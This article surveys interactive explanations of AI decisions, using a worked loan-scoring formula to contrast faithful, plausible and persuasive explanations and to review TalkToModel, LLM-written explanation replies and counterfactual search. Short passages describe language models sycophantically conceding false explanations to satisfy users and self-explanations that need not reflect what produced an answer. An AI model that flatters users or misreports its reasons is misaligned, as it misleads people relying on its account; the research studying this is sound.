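# Interactive explanations of AI decisions, and whether explanations negotiated with users are faithful

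## What interactive explanations are and what faithfulness means

Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain to people why an automated system produced a particular output. Most of its methods produce static explanations, in which the system shows a chart, a list of factors or a paragraph of text once. An interactive explanation is one the user can question, vary, edit or dispute. Doctors, loan applicants and auditors want different things from an explanation, and interaction lets each of them steer it towards what they need. It also lets them influence the explanation's content, although they usually cannot inspect the model it describes. A negotiated explanation is the account that results from this exchange between user and system. It can be wrong about what produced the outcome even when the user is completely satisfied with it.

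Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula:

score = 0.5 × credit history + 0.01 × income − 0.005 × loan

Credit history is 1 for a clean record and 0 otherwise; income and loan are in thousands. The bank approves any application that scores 0.8 or more. An applicant with a clean history, an income of 45 and a requested loan of 60 scores 0.5 + 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.65, so the bank turns her down. Real credit models are larger and much harder to read, but anyone can check an explanation of this one by hand.

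She can do four things with an explanation of the refusal. She can ask what counted against her, and how much. She can change the input to see whether the output changes, and each changed input is called a counterfactual. For example, raising her income to 60 or cutting the loan to 30 brings the score to exactly 0.8. She can edit the reasons, for instance by striking out the size of the loan because her brother has guaranteed the debt. Or she can argue that the bank decided wrongly. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) made an early case for systems that allow this kind of interaction, and its examples include a refused mortgage applicant. It described users asking follow-up questions, asking for the smallest change that would alter the output, and contesting the prediction.

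Someone who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want an explanation or may be starting an argument, and the two are easy to confuse. In *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2004) distinguishes them by whether the listener already accepts the claim. An explanation helps her understand something she accepts as fact, while an argument gives her reasons to accept something she doubts. The bank's system therefore needs good reasons to argue for the refusal, but to explain it, the system needs the reasons the formula used, whether or not they are good.

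### Faithful, plausible, persuasive, correct

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it seems reasonable to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that in many papers researchers conflated the two or didn't state which one they were testing, and urged the field to keep them separate.

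The loan example shows the difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one. Suppose the applicant has held the same job for twelve years. If a loan officer tells her that this made no difference, his explanation is faithful because the formula has no term for employment, though she may well find it hard to believe. If he instead tells her that the bank refused because she has moved house three times in two years, his explanation sounds plausible but is unfaithful, since the formula has no term for addresses either.

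Persuasiveness is the degree to which an explanation moves people towards the model's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Researchers often use the word as a synonym for plausibility, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines both as being convincing towards the prediction, whether or not the model is correct or the interpretation faithful. But a reason can seem sensible without changing the listener's mind. A loan applicant who is told "Your loan is large for your income" may agree and still want the loan. If she is told "People in your position usually lose the house", she may accept the refusal. If she would in fact have repaid every instalment, the second explanation has persuaded her to accept a wrong answer.

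Correctness is a property of the answer, and judging it requires a standard outside the model, in this case whether she would have repaid. A lender rarely learns this about people it refuses. A wrong refusal can have a faithful explanation, because "you scored 0.65 and needed 0.80" describes the decision accurately whether or not she would have repaid. The invented story about house moves would still be unfaithful if the refusal were right. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want explanations of a model's mistakes as much as of its successes, and they warn against judging faithfulness by comparing an explanation with the answer or the reasons a human would have given.

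Usefulness is also separate from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon perform better with these highlights because the punctuation would reveal the errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. In their more worrying case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge.

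They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which the two differ. Calling the explanation "unfaithful" for that reason does little to show whether it is good enough for a given use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring the degree of faithfulness as an open problem, since nobody can observe the decision process directly.

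### Where the explanation comes from

The loan formula can serve as its own explanation. Explaining a model with millions of parameters requires a description shorter than the model itself, and the common methods of producing one fail in different ways.

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. For the applicant, these numbers are the three terms of the sum: +0.50, +0.45 and −0.30. Even in this sum, the numbers depend on a baseline. Her income helped her by 0.45 compared with an income of zero, but hurt her by 0.15 compared with an applicant who earns 60. Both figures are faithful as long as the system states the baseline.

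A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one so that users can examine the simple one instead. LIME, a widely used method, fits such a model around a single case. Suppose the bank keeps its formula secret and publishes the rule "approve anyone who earns 60 or more". Among people with a clean history who want to borrow 60, the rule and the formula always agree. But someone with the same history who earns 50 and wants to borrow 30 scores 0.85 and gets the loan, though the rule would refuse it. A surrogate's fidelity is the rate at which it agrees with the model it imitates. A surrogate with high fidelity may still be unfaithful, because it might match the decisions by using a different input, such as a postcode that happens to track income.

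Language models can also explain their own answers. A self-explanation is a model's statement of why it gave an answer, and a chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before the final answer. Only text written before the answer can influence it, and neither kind is guaranteed to be faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, with no separate record of how the prediction came about. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that tuning models on human ratings could work against faithful self-explanation. However, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), predictor models forecast another model's behaviour better when they had its self-explanations, and for the best models the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong forecasts. Self-explanations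 therefore carry some information about the model, but this doesn't establish how far any particular one can be trusted.

### What a negotiation can change

The applicant in the earlier example objects that the size of her loan should not count, because her brother has guaranteed it. The exchange can end in three ways.

Her belief may change if, for example, she had assumed that her credit history caused the rejection and the system shows her that it added its full 0.5, while the loan subtracted 0.30. She now believes something true about the formula, which has not changed.

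The bank may instead change the model. If it lowers the weight on guaranteed loans from 0.005 to 0.002, she scores 0.5 + 0.45 − 0.12 = 0.83 and gets the loan, and the new explanation faithfully describes the new formula. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe a working email classifier by Kulesza and colleagues that showed users which words had counted for and against a category and let them adjust the weights, so that correcting the explanation also corrected the classifier. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) includes corrective feedback, through which the user changes what is being explained, among the basic forms of interaction. However, the new explanation does not describe the earlier refusal. The old weight produced that decision, so an auditor who wants to understand it needs the old explanation.

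In the third ending, only the wording changes. The system concedes her point, drops the loan from its list of reasons and attributes the refusal to income alone, but the weight on the loan stays at 0.005. User and system now agree, but a false explanation has replaced a true one. If the loan had not counted, she would have scored 0.95 and been approved. The false explanation also gives her no reason to ask for 30 instead of 60, which the bank would have approved.

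Rewording an explanation is often harmless. If she cannot earn more, she may ask for a version that leaves her income alone, and the system can replace "you would need to earn 60" with "you would need to borrow 30". Both statements are true of the formula. Sokol and Flach built a system that lets users personalise explanations in this way, by choosing which features may appear in a counterfactual. They used a decision tree, a model made of explicit branching rules, partly so they could check the explanations against its structure. Rewording becomes unfaithful when it introduces a false claim about the model.

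Negotiation pushes in that direction because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful. If they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. They can object to an explanation that seems unreasonable, so each round of objections tends to remove what they find implausible, and nothing in the conversation itself brings the explanation back in line with what the model did. Sycophancy adds to this effect in language models, which tend to adopt what the user says or seems to want even when it is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues name sycophancy as one source of the plausibility of self-explanations. The three endings can also look much the same to the applicant, since she accepts the explanation in each, and someone has to check the formula to find out which ending she got.

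### Explanation as conversation

Much of the case for involving users rests on how people explain things to one another. The psychologist Denis Hilton argued that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than". His example in *A conversational model of causal explanation* (1991) is the American decision to drop the atom bomb on Japan. If the question is why the United States did this rather than win by conventional means, the answer is about the lives that would have been lost in an island-by-island campaign, but if it is why the United States bombed Japan in 1945 rather than North Korea in 1951, the answer is about the later risk of nuclear retaliation. The applicant's question also leaves the comparison unstated. She failed because of the loan if she is comparing herself with a colleague on her salary who borrowed 30, and because of her income if the comparison is with a sister who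 earns 60 and borrowed the same amount. Both answers are faithful, but the system cannot select the one she wants without information about whom she has in mind.

This line of work reached AI researchers largely through Tim Miller, a computer scientist who surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. His *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports four findings. People want contrasts of the kind Hilton described. They expect one or two causes picked from many, and the selection is biased. They find causes more satisfying than statistical generalisations. Explanation is also social, because the explainer fits it to what the listener seems to believe already. In one experiment Miller recounts, participants explained the same schoolyard assault differently depending on whether their listener already knew about the attacker or about the fight. Such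 tailoring is faithful as long as the explainer chooses among true causes. Hilton's model separates finding the cause from presenting it, and a negotiation that changes the presentation without going back to the cause no longer relies on what the first step found.

Early systems were less prone to this problem. Expert systems, which reasoned with hand-written rules, could answer a why-question by printing the chain of inferences they had followed. Walton notes that these traces often explained little to users who lacked the system's knowledge. Later programs such as Alison Cawsey's EDGE, which taught complex principles through dialogue, kept a model of what the user knew and updated it as the user asked questions. Miller suspects that interactive explanation then faded because researchers turned from rules to machine learning, where producing any readable explanation was already difficult.

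For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 practitioners who used explanations at work, for half an hour each: 14 doctors who also did research, and 12 policy researchers who studied financial models, including loan approval models. Twenty-four said without prompting that they wanted interactive dialogue, and one more wanted it when asked. Many imagined questioning a model as they would a colleague. Twenty-four also wanted the system to state the explanation's accuracy as part of the dialogue. One complained, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!"

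These are stated wishes from a small group who already used explanation tools, so they cannot show that dialogue improves decisions. Testing that requires controlled studies. Only 11 of the 26 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood any of the other methods they used. Seventeen wanted the system to choose the method for them. Users who neither understand the methods nor choose them depend on the dialogue itself to reveal when its explanations are poor.

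More recently, *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) argues that faithfulness is not enough, because a technically faithful explanation can be "conversationally inert", meaning that it neither adapts to the person nor invites a reply. Their example is Margaret, who is 72 and uses a medication app. The app flags a pattern for her to raise with her doctor. When she asks what she said that was worrying, it lists fatigue on five of the last seven days, average blood pressure of 142/91 and a medication adherence score of 61%. The answer is accurate, but she reads it twice and says nothing at her next appointment. Mathur and Desai propose that the app spread the answer over several turns and adjust to signs of confusion.

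Margaret is a composite drawn from earlier research, and the paper is a provocation that reports no experiment, so her silence illustrates a failure but does not show how common it is. In the paper's third scenario, David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination, and it replies that it put family-friendly parks first because he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. This is the responsiveness that Margaret lacked, and David is pleased, but he has no way of knowing whether his remarks shaped the recommendation or the assistant only used them afterwards to justify it.

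A system can use its conversation with a user to make an explanation easier to understand, but also to make it sound right whether or not it is faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an explanation should help people act, but they put faithfulness first because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. In the loan case, an explanation can meet both demands. "Your score was 0.65 against a threshold of 0.80" is faithful but doesn't tell the applicant what to do. "Ask for 30 instead of 60 and we will approve it" is just as faithful and gives her something she can act on, but the system has to run the formula again before offering it.

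## Asking a system questions about its decision

Suppose the loan applicant types "How much did the size of my loan matter?" A conversational explanation system has to turn her question into a calculation on the bank's model. A common design parses the question, picks an explanation method that suits it, runs the method on the model and writes up the output as a sentence. An error at any of these steps carries through to the answer, which is all the applicant sees.

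In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) describe TalkToModel, a working system that answers questions about any classifier that takes tabular data, such as loan applications or patient records.

### Reading the question

TalkToModel translates each question into a small command language. For example, "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" becomes `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`. The filter selects the people, and "topk" lists the features that matter most to the model's predictions about them. Other commands change a value, request a prediction, rank a single feature, search for counterfactuals or look for patterns in the model's mistakes. Two more retrieve the last filter and the last operation, so that a user can ask "What if they were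 twenty years older?" without describing the group again. The language takes its feature names from the dataset, so a bank's version would accept "income" but not "blood pressure".

A language model translates the user's questions into commands. Slack and colleagues trained versions of T5, a language model from Google, on 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands per dataset, which they generated from 687 templates. To test them, they wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets (credit risk, diabetes and criminal reoffending) and paid crowd workers to rephrase them. The largest T5 produced exactly the right command for 63.5% of the credit questions, 66.4% of the reoffending questions and 76.8% of the diabetes questions. On questions that needed a combination of commands absent from the training data, its accuracy fell to 44.6%, 24.1% and 51.2% respectively. Exact match is a strict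 test, because a command can differ from the reference and still return the right answer. Newer language models would probably do better.

A misread question is hard to notice because it still gets an answer. TalkToModel prevents the language model from writing anything outside the command language, so every translation runs, including the wrong ones. If the applicant asks "What if I had borrowed 20 less?", the correct command lowers her loan from 60 to 40, which gives a score of 0.75 and another refusal. But the "change" command can also set a value, and if the parser sets the loan to 20, the score is 0.85 and the bank approves. That answer is correct for a loan of 20, but she asked about a loan of 40. TalkToModel reduces this risk by restating the filter and the changed value in its reply, so an attentive user can catch the mistake.

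In a user study, Slack and colleagues found only 6 questions out of more than 1,000 that the conversational part of the system failed to resolve. But participants were working through prepared questions about the model, many phrased much like the system's commands. People worried about their own refused loan are likely to word their questions less clearly.

### Choosing a method

Once the system has a command, it needs a method to answer that command. The table shows common pairings of commands and methods, with the results each method would give for the applicant.

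| Question | Method | What it computes | Result for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why was I refused? | SHAP | Adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how far each one moves the output from a baseline | +0.50, +0.45 and −0.30, from a baseline of zero |
| Why was I refused? | LIME | Fits a simple linear model to the outputs for slightly altered copies of the case | Weights of 0.5, 0.01 and −0.005 |
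| Why wasn't I approved? | Counterfactual search | Looks for small changes to the input that would flip the outcome | Earn 60, or borrow 30 |
| What if I earned 50? | A new prediction | Changes the input and runs the model again | 0.70, still refused |
| How does income affect scores in general? | Partial dependence plot | Gives everyone in the data the same income, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other incomes | A line that rises by 0.01 per thousand |

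Slack and colleagues found that their command language could express 30 of 31 typical questions that other researchers had drawn from interviews with designers of AI products. But running a command doesn't always fully answer the question. TalkToModel handles "Why is this instance not predicted to be Q?" by computing feature importance for outcome Q. When there are only two outcomes, the importances for approval are those for refusal with the signs reversed, so "Why wasn't I approved?" returns the same list as "Why was I refused?" The applicant still doesn't get the comparison that, according to Hilton, a why-question contains.

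The question bank also includes how far an applicant's details could change without altering the prediction. TalkToModel generates 100 counterfactuals and reports the smallest changes among them. If the search misses a smaller change that also flips the outcome, the reported safe range is too wide.

The applicant's question about how much the size of her loan mattered has a similar problem. A ranking by importance puts loan size third out of three factors, so she could reasonably conclude that it hardly mattered, although she would have been approved if the system had ignored it. The ranking is faithful, but it only compares the factors with each other, and she wanted to know whether the size of her loan changed the decision.

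### How close the attribution comes

The loan formula is simple enough for SHAP and LIME to describe exactly. On a complex model they only approximate, and they often give different explanations. LIME's explanation of the same prediction can also change with the kernel width, a setting that controls how similar an altered copy must be to count.

TalkToModel therefore runs five candidates, LIME at four widths and a version of SHAP, and keeps the one that scores highest on a test of faithfulness. The test adds small random noise to the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction moves:

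Fudge(f, x, m) = (1/N) Σ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m)|

Here f is the model, x is the case, and m marks the features that receive the noise εₙ. The system averages over N = 10,000 noisy copies for the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to half of the features, and adds up the results. If the explanation identifies the features that matter, adding noise to them should change the prediction a lot. When two candidates score within 0.01 of each other, the system picks the one whose ranking is more stable under small changes to the input.

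This score depends only on which features rank highest by absolute size, so it ignores signs. An explanation that gave the applicant's loan +0.30 instead of −0.30 would score just as well, although it would imply that borrowing more had helped her. The score also ignores the order of the lower half of the features.

Slack and colleagues report that their selected explanations beat SHAP and LIME on an outside benchmark. On the diabetes data, changing the features that the selected explanations ranked in the top half moved predictions by 0.107 on average, against 0.083 for SHAP and at most 0.072 for LIME. But the system chose the best of five candidate explanations using nearly the same measure as the benchmark, so some advantage was almost certain, and the best candidate can still describe the model poorly.

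Users can override the selection by asking for a particular method. *Mediators* (Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, 2022), which proposes conversational systems that explain language models, lists "Could you show me the LIME instead of the Shapley Values explanation?" among the follow-up questions such a system should handle. This is useful to experts who know why the two methods differ. It also lets users who dislike one explanation keep asking until they get one they like better, so the faithfulness score no longer determines which explanation they end up with.

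### Turning the result into prose

TalkToModel writes its replies by filling in templates, because Slack and colleagues wanted to prevent a language model from inventing content. But a template can still add an interpretation. In their sample conversation about diabetes, body mass index has an average importance rank of 2.86 out of 8 among patients over thirty, and the reply calls it "highly important". The explanation method produced the rank, but a person had to decide that it counted as "highly important". Lakkaraju and colleagues imagine a conversation about lung cancer in which the system says that living in a city has a "significant effect" and adds that changing it can flip 4 of 15 predictions. Because the system gives the count, a reader who thinks 4 of 15 is not very many can disagree with the word "significant".

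Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a standard dashboard in a study of 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each participant used each tool to answer five questions about a diabetes model. The healthcare workers were right on 91.8% of the questions they completed with TalkToModel and 66.1% of those they completed with the dashboard. The trained group scored 100% with TalkToModel and 62.5% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard.

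These differences are large, but the questions tested only whether people could get the tools' output, such as whether glucose ranked above age for patient 49, and not whether that output was faithful to the model. The healthcare workers reported more trust in TalkToModel as they went through the questions, and the paper warns that easier access could create a false sense of trust.

Templates make conversation stiff, so many designers would rather have a language model write the replies. Feustel, Rach and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. They took 20 exchanges from an earlier study of loan and diabetes predictions and had an OpenAI GPT model write a new reply to each. The prompt contained the prediction, the explanation, the conversation so far and an instruction to invent nothing.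 Nine experts and eleven laypeople then rated the new replies and the original templates from 1 to 5, though not everyone rated every exchange.

Both experts and laypeople found the language model's replies more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. Experts rated the templates higher on factual correctness, with an average of 4.54 against 3.82 for the language model. Laypeople rated the language model slightly higher, at 3.79 against 3.59, but that difference could easily be chance.

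The gap among experts depended heavily on the type of explanation:

| Type of explanation | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Written domain knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.49 | 3.68 |
| SHAP | 4.55 | 2.35 |

The SHAP failures occurred because the earlier study had flipped the axis of its bar charts to make them easier for laypeople, and the language model sometimes reverted to the usual reading even though the prompt explained the change. It could therefore report that a feature had helped when it had hurt. With counterfactuals, the model sometimes dropped a condition that the result depended on. In the loan case, that would be like telling the applicant "earn 60 and we will approve you" without mentioning that she must also borrow no more than 60.

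These ratings do not measure what share of the replies contained a mistake. They are also unreliable, because even the three experts who agreed most showed almost no agreement on factual correctness overall (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.018, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and the SHAP figure is based on five replies. It is more worrying that laypeople still preferred the language model's SHAP replies, because this suggests that users of such a system would not notice the problem.

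### Tools or the model's own text

In some systems, a language model interprets the question and writes the reply, but ordinary code computes the explanation by running a method such as SHAP on a separate model. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) built the system in *Explanation Navigator* this way so that the language model would not have to produce any numbers. The language model can still choose the wrong method or misdescribe the result, as it did with the flipped bar charts, but anyone with access to the code can rerun it and compare its output with the reply.

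EMCEE, a system described in *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), lacks that check. It receives one finished explanation of an image classifier's decision and answers follow-up questions without running anything. To reduce false statements, Zhang and colleagues trained it on conversations it had generated itself, after a separate detector had removed the turns that looked wrong. The detector was right on 79.5% of test sentences. It had learned from general statements about machine learning and explanation methods, so it might detect a false claim about what LIME can do, but it had no information about why the classifier labelled a particular photograph as it did.

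A self-explanation reduces the four steps to one, because the model replies without an explanation method being run. Feldhus and colleagues illustrate the difference with a made-up example in which a model classifies "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as a positive review. Feature attribution picks out "best" and "unpredictable", and a search for weaknesses shows that replacing "best" with "finest" flips the prediction to negative. A generated rationale reads "Unpredictable comedies are funny." This sounds sensible but doesn't show that the classification depends on the choice between two near-synonyms. Asking the model to elaborate would produce more text of the same kind, but changing the word and running the model again would reveal the problem.

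### Conclusions the explanation does not support

Even if every step works, the user can draw a false conclusion from a faithful answer and make it part of the account she takes away. Xuan and colleagues first studied how this happens in interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. The participants looked at a neural network's score for "Alex", who had applied for a higher credit card limit. They saw three explanations one at a time: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve, the single-person version of a partial dependence plot, shows how Alex's score would change if one of his details changed and the rest stayed the same.

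For each explanation, the researchers asked which features had mattered most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation could answer all four questions. Participants read the information shown correctly, but they rarely noticed when the answer was missing and worked one out from their own assumptions. All nine ranked the features by the shape or steepness of the ICE curves. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important. Four used the SHAP chart to predict what would happen if a feature increased, and one of them reasoned that Alex needed to raise three features because they had contributed negatively.

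That last inference can backfire. Suppose a bank gives its best scores to people with three credit cards and lower scores to those with more or fewer. Someone with six cards would see a negative contribution, decide to get a seventh and lower her score further.

Xuan and colleagues call an explanation "leaky" when users need to know something about how the method works to tell what follows from its output. Showing all three explanations together did not solve the problem. Participants tended to stick with a favourite and either ignore the others or treat them as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told people why their earlier reading was wrong. After reading about feature importance, one participant still preferred to get the ranking from the ICE curves.

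Their Explanation Navigator adds the missing correction. It identifies what the user wants to know and checks this against a written description of what the current explanation can and cannot show. If the explanation cannot answer the question, the system gives the reason and offers one that can. The design draws on teaching research showing that people revise a misconception more readily when a text both refutes it and supplies the right answer.

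An online experiment tested both parts with 316 participants, who received either SHAP charts or ICE curves in one of three conditions. A baseline group saw the explanation with a short note on what it shows. A "scope disclosure" group could also question a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation could not support an answer. The third group used the full Navigator, which added a second explanation. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Then, without the chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. The correct answer to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

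| Correctly answered "cannot tell" | Baseline | Scope disclosure | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP charts | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits helped, and offering a second explanation helped further. When people used the full Navigator, their accuracy on the four questions that the explanation could answer rose from 67.6% to 80.4% with SHAP charts and by 13.4 percentage points with ICE curves. This suggests that the chatbots did not simply lead people to choose "cannot tell" more often, which should have lowered accuracy on those questions.

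The gain over the baseline is harder to interpret than the difference between the chatbots, because the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the baseline group about 10. Some of the gain may come from extra time with the material. The two chatbot groups spent similar amounts of time and asked similar numbers of questions, which makes it more likely that the second explanation produced the further gain. No group received a second explanation without a statement of limits, so the evidence that this approach fails comes only from the nine interviews.

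Such corrections seem to be needed often. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers used a language model to sort the questions participants asked the chatbots, and 77.5% went beyond the explanation shown. Even with the full Navigator, people failed to recognise more than a third of the cases in which they could not tell the answer. Participants who were told only what the SHAP chart could not show also rated it as less detailed than the baseline group did, although both groups saw the same kind of chart. A company that judges its explanations by user satisfaction would therefore have a reason to leave out their limits.

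## Changing the input to see what would alter the outcome

Some of the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed used a SHAP chart to predict what would happen if a feature increased, which the chart cannot show. A more direct way to find out is to change the feature and run the model again. The user can pick the change and have the system report the new output, as when the loan applicant asks what would happen if she earned 50. She can also name the output she wants, such as approval, and have the system search for a small change that produces it.

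### Running the model on a changed input

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source program from Google that lets users select a case, edit its values and rerun the model without writing code. In the paper's running example, a neural network predicts from US census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. One person in the data had capital gains of $3,411, and the network gave them a score of 0.336 for high income. Raising the gains to $20,000 increased the score to 0.991.

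The rerun showed only that the network gives this person a score of 0.991 with capital gains of $20,000, though a user could easily conclude that it treats higher gains in general as a sign of higher income. The What-If Tool can also find the most similar person in the data who received the opposite prediction. That person was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains. A plot of the score across the whole range of gains showed why this was possible, since small gains lowered the score while large gains or none did not. The user needed many more reruns to learn this general rule.

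Rerunning a model on changed inputs also does not show why the outcome changed or stayed the same. Wexler and colleagues report that a machine learning researcher used the tool on a model already in production and found that one feature, which the researcher had expected to matter a great deal, made no difference to any case they looked at. The researcher checked the code and found a bug that kept the feature from reaching the model. The reruns would have looked the same if the model had learned to ignore the feature, so the researcher needed the code to tell the two explanations apart.

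### Searching for a change that flips the outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people statements such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." They argued that people can act on such a statement, or use it to contest the decision, without understanding the model's internal workings. Their method finds the changed input x′ by solving

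arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f is the model and y′ is the output the user wants. The first term is the squared gap between the model's output for x′ and the target. The second, d, is the distance between x′ and x. The weight λ sets how much the gap matters compared with the distance. If λ is small, the best-scoring x′ is almost the same as the original application and misses the target, so the program solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough. It also starts from several random points, because a search can get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

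Getting close to the target may not be enough when the decision is yes or no. If the search stops at an application that scores 0.79, just short of the target, the bank would still refuse it. The system therefore has to run the model on the final x′ and check the decision before showing x′ to anyone.

The result also depends heavily on how the system measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

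d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values for feature k and the median value. The applicant needs another 0.15 points, which she can get by earning 15 more or borrowing 30 less. Suppose the typical gap is 10 for incomes and 30 for loans. Her distances are then 1.5 for the raise and 1.0 for the smaller loan, so the system tells her to borrow 30. If the typical gap for loans were 15, the smaller loan would have a distance of 2.0 and the system would tell her to earn 60. The bank's formula is the same in both cases, and only the other applicants have changed. Nothing in the distance reflects whether she could actually get a raise.

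This measure adds up absolute changes, which tends to produce answers that alter only a few features. Squaring the changes spreads them across more features. With plain squared distance, the applicant's nearest counterfactual would be to earn 57 and borrow 54, which also scores exactly 0.8 but is harder to remember and plan around.

### Choosing among true answers

"Earn 60" and "borrow 30" are both correct under the formula, but the first may lead the applicant to wait until she finds a better-paid job, and the second to look for a cheaper house. Which answer she hears also affects whether she believes she was refused for earning too little or for asking for too much. A bank that prefers to make small loans could tell everyone to borrow less, and an auditor who checked those answers against the formula would find no mistakes.

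Leaving out a counterfactual can also hide discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to produce models biased against black students. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. For black students, these counterfactuals changed the exam score and also changed the student's race to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. For white students, they changed only the exam score, so a white student who saw only their own counterfactual would have had no sign that race mattered, even though the same network made the predictions for both groups. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is therefore not evidence that the prediction doesn't depend on race.

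Showing several counterfactuals makes it less likely that one of them will dominate the user's view. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, which searches for several at once. Its objective keeps the terms for reaching the desired outcome and staying close to the original, and adds a reward for counterfactuals that differ from each other. For two counterfactuals at distance D, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if D is 1. The designer sets the weight on this reward, and a higher weight tends to produce counterfactuals further from the user's actual situation. DiCE is still a reference point for newer methods such as *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026).

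Mothilal and colleagues call counterfactual explanations "always truthful" about the model because they come directly from its outputs, but this is true only of counterfactuals that flip the prediction. Nearly all the counterfactuals generated by their method, DiCE, did so in tests on four datasets. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports similar results on three datasets, but on hospital triage data the share that flipped the prediction ranged from 68% to 99%. On that data, a system that didn't check whether each counterfactual flipped the prediction could have shown users many false ones.

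### Inputs that could not exist

A search algorithm can vary the input numbers freely, so it can return people who could not exist. In the law school data, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the first search by Wachter and colleagues returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned a grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Their distance measure had treated a one-point change in grades as equal to a one-point change in exam score. Dividing each change by the feature's typical spread brought the grades back into a normal range.

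Unrealistic combinations of features are harder to rule out. One of DiCE's examples starts with an unmarried 22-year-old woman who finished high school and works in a service job. To get a prediction of high income, the first counterfactual changes her into a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. The network would predict a high income for that person, so the explanation is faithful, but she can hardly use it as advice. Mothilal and colleagues let users fix features or limit their range, and they filter out results that violate known causal relationships, such as gaining a degree while getting younger.

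Wachter and colleagues defend leaving causal relationships out. Accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to laypeople, and a counterfactual can also help someone find errors in their data, which need not follow any causal pattern. If the applicant already earns 60 and the bank mistyped it as 45, she can spot the mistake when she is told "you would need to earn 60".

The What-If Tool chooses its counterfactuals from the existing data instead of inventing people. However, the nearest real person may differ from the user in several ways at once, and the comparison doesn't show which of those differences mattered.

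### Adding and withdrawing constraints

Users often realize they cannot change something only when a system suggests changing it. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that lets users add and withdraw constraints between searches. The constraints are linear equations and inequalities, which can specify, for example, that age can only increase or that birthplace must stay the same. The tool can return a range of acceptable values as well as a single point. Its interface is for developers who write Python, so a loan applicant would need someone to help her use it.

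Suppose she first rules out any change in her income or credit history. The system tells her she can borrow 30 or less. She then adds that she needs to borrow at least 40, and the search finds nothing, because an income of 45 with a loan of 40 scores only 0.75. When she withdraws the constraint on income, the system can suggest earning 50 and borrowing 40, which scores 0.8. Each answer, including the empty one, is true of the formula, because her constraints only limited what the search could return.

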